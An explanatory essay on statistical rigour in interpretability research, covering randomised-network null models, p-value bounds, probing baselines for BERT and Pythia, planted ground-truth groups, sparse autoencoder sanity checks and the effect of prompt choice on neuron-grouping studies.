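If 5,281 neuron groups each had a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, about 264 would pass. Neuroscientists showed the same problem in 2009, when they put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested a very large number of places without correcting for how many would pass by chance.

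*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation of a network is a statistical estimate, and that researchers should report it with its uncertainty and test it against networks that lack the mechanism in question. They would run the whole method on $B$ randomised networks and calculate

$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$

where $T$ is the method's score on the real network, $T_b$ is its score on randomised network $b$, and the numerator counts how many of these did at least as well. A small $p$ means that chance rarely produces such a high score. The value can never be lower than $1/(B+1)$.

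By this standard, many grouping studies use too few comparisons. The same formula applies when the comparisons are random groups instead of random networks. The lowest possible p-value is 0.02 with Filan and colleagues' 50 shuffles, 0.05 with Hod and colleagues' 19 random groups, 0.17 with Xu's five random sets, and 0.5 with Pochinkov and colleagues' single untrained copy of each model. Shilov and colleagues also report only one shuffled set, but their figure averages over so many groups and prompts that another shuffle would probably give almost the same result.

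The choice of null model can change the conclusion. In one of the paper's experiments, simple classifiers learned to detect whether a film review is positive from the activations of BERT, an older language model. Every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the copies. Much of the information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so a layer can contain it without beating the copies. Guessing is therefore the wrong comparison for someone who wants to know what the trained layers add.

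A third experiment used Pythia-160m's representations of place names to predict the places' latitude and longitude. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random blocks reduced that to 38% by the last layer, and trained blocks did better than random ones. Someone who compared the last layer only with guessing would have attributed all the geographic information in the embeddings to the blocks.

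The paper's deeper concern is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, and more randomised copies can't fix this. In the "an" group, for example, several smaller sets preserve the prediction about as well as all six neurons, and a sufficiency test can't determine which of these sets is "the" group. The paper recommends reporting every explanation that passes and adding interventions that distinguish between them. Shilov and colleagues did something similar when they tried all 64 combinations, but that becomes impossible for large groups, since 42 neurons have over four trillion combinations.

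A claim of transfer depends on eventually testing the hypotheses that grouping generates. Requiring a full statistical treatment at the start, while grouping is still exploratory, could slow down the search for ideas. According to the paper, its framework isn't meant for work that only generates hypotheses.

### Networks with known groups

To test whether a grouping method gives correct results, researchers need networks whose groups they already know, because null models can only show that a result isn't an accident. They could place four small digit classifiers side by side in one network, with zero weights between them and each reading its own quarter of a larger image. If they then shuffle the order of the neurons, a grouping method should recover the four classifiers. The task gets harder if the classifiers are weakly connected, differ in size, or share some neurons. In a transformer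 without normalisation, each small model could use its own part of the residual stream, and rotating the stream would hide the division without changing the outputs.

The adjusted Rand index is a suitable score. It measures how often two divisions agree on whether a pair of neurons belongs together, corrected so that identical divisions score 1 and random ones average 0. Without the correction, two random divisions of a network into 12 equal groups would score about 0.85, because most pairs would be apart in both.

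Work on sparse autoencoders shows why such tests should be realistic. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial activations with 100 dimensions, each the sum of an average of 20 features drawn from 3,200 known ones. They gave four types of autoencoder the right number of features and the right sparsity. When all features were equally common, one type recovered 99.9% of them and the other three almost none, although those three explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, the best type recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, and nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

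A grouping method could have the same weakness, since Shilov and colleagues' method links two neurons only if they appear together at least five times. The planted groups should therefore include some that matter on only a few inputs. Korznikov and colleagues planted features rather than neuron groups, so their percentages don't apply to grouping methods, but one could still score well overall and fail in the same way.

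For real language models, the best available substitute is to test against a partly known answer. Besides ranking addition neurons, Shilov and colleagues compared their score with the neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found for questions about hours and months. The top 40 neurons in layer 18 included 20 of the 26 found for hours and 13 of the 16 found for months. But this tests only the ranking step, on prompts chosen for the task. A full test would check whether the method still groups these neurons together when most of the prompts are unrelated to arithmetic.

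### Stability across training runs

Training the same network again from different random weights gives a network that works about equally well, but neuron 17 in one run has no particular relation to neuron 17 in another. Researchers can still compare groups by the inputs on which they matter. If a group in one run explains 1,000 prompts, its closest match in another explains 1,200, and 800 are the same, the overlap is 800 of the 1,400 distinct prompts, or 57%. Two random sets of those sizes from ten million prompts would share about 0.1 prompts on average. A better baseline is the overlap between shuffled groups from the two runs, because influential neurons may matter on the same prompts whichever neurons they are grouped with.

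Bushnaq and colleagues' results show how a single run can make an average misleading. In the first layer of the addition network, their method found purer features than principal components on average, but only because of one run, in which 13 of its top features had a single frequency, compared with 5 for principal components. In the other four runs, principal components did as well or slightly better. The CIFAR-10 results are more convincing because they were consistent in all five runs.

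Five training runs take little compute for a digit classifier but a lot for a large language model. A check that needs no new training is to split the prompts in half, build groups from each half, and count how many groups appear in both. Shilov and colleagues report that their groups are sensitive to the data behind the graph, so this check would be worth running even on one model. It can't replace new training runs, because a group could appear in both halves and still be an accident of how that model was trained.

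### Autoencoder features as a rival

Groups that beat every null model could still be worse than those produced by another method. Arora and colleagues found that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, but their finding is about the units, not the groups built from them. A fair comparison would use the same layers and prompts, the same number of groups, and the same number of units left on in each test. It would compare six neurons in six layers with six features from six autoencoders.

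Replacing a layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction changes the prediction even with every feature left on. Adding the reconstruction error back avoids this, but it also leaves in some of the information that a sufficiency test should remove. Reporting results with and without the error added back would show how much this choice affects them.

The autoencoders should also be compared with randomized versions. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders in which either the features' directions or the patterns of activity that trigger them stayed random or nearly so. In Gemma-2-2B, these did almost as well as ordinary autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for using features to edit facts. One version let each direction turn up to 37° from its random start, so it could still learn a good deal. Even so, neuron groups that only matched an ordinary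 autoencoder on these scores might not reveal anything that a nearly random method would miss.

### The choice of prompts

Shilov and colleagues took their new test prompts from nearly the same mixture of sources as the prompts used to find the groups, so the similar coverage doesn't show that the groups would work on a different kind of text. The prompts used to find the groups also included 46,000 built around famous passages that the model may have memorised, while the test prompts included none of this kind.

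The objection by testingthewaters that the choice of text affects how interpretable single neurons look also applies to groups of neurons. The post proposes harder texts, including rare tokens that make models behave strangely. It also suggests inventing a random process, showing the model some observations from it, and asking for the next one. No training text could contain the pattern, so the model has to work it out from the prompt.

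By the post's proposed standard, an explanation should predict behaviour better than reading the prompt does. The "an" group only partly meets this standard, because it helps predict the effects of interventions but adds little to predictions of what the model will say without them. Anyone who reads a prompt ending in "an" can guess that the next word starts with a vowel, but they couldn't tell from the prompt that switching off six particular neurons will make Llama say "crucial" instead of "essential".

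Digit classifiers raise the same problem in a milder form, because MNIST images are clean and centred. A grouping that holds for them might not hold for rotated digits, photographs of clothing or noise. The choice of data can also distort the comparison between networks. If the language model is tested on text from the whole web and the digit classifier on only ten kinds of image, the language model's groups may look worse because its inputs are more varied. Researchers could separate the effect of the inputs from that of the network by testing each network on both a narrow and a broad set, for example simple stories and then web pages for the language model. If coverage falls sharply from the narrow set to the broad one, the prompts are responsible, since the model's transformer design and size are the same in both tests.
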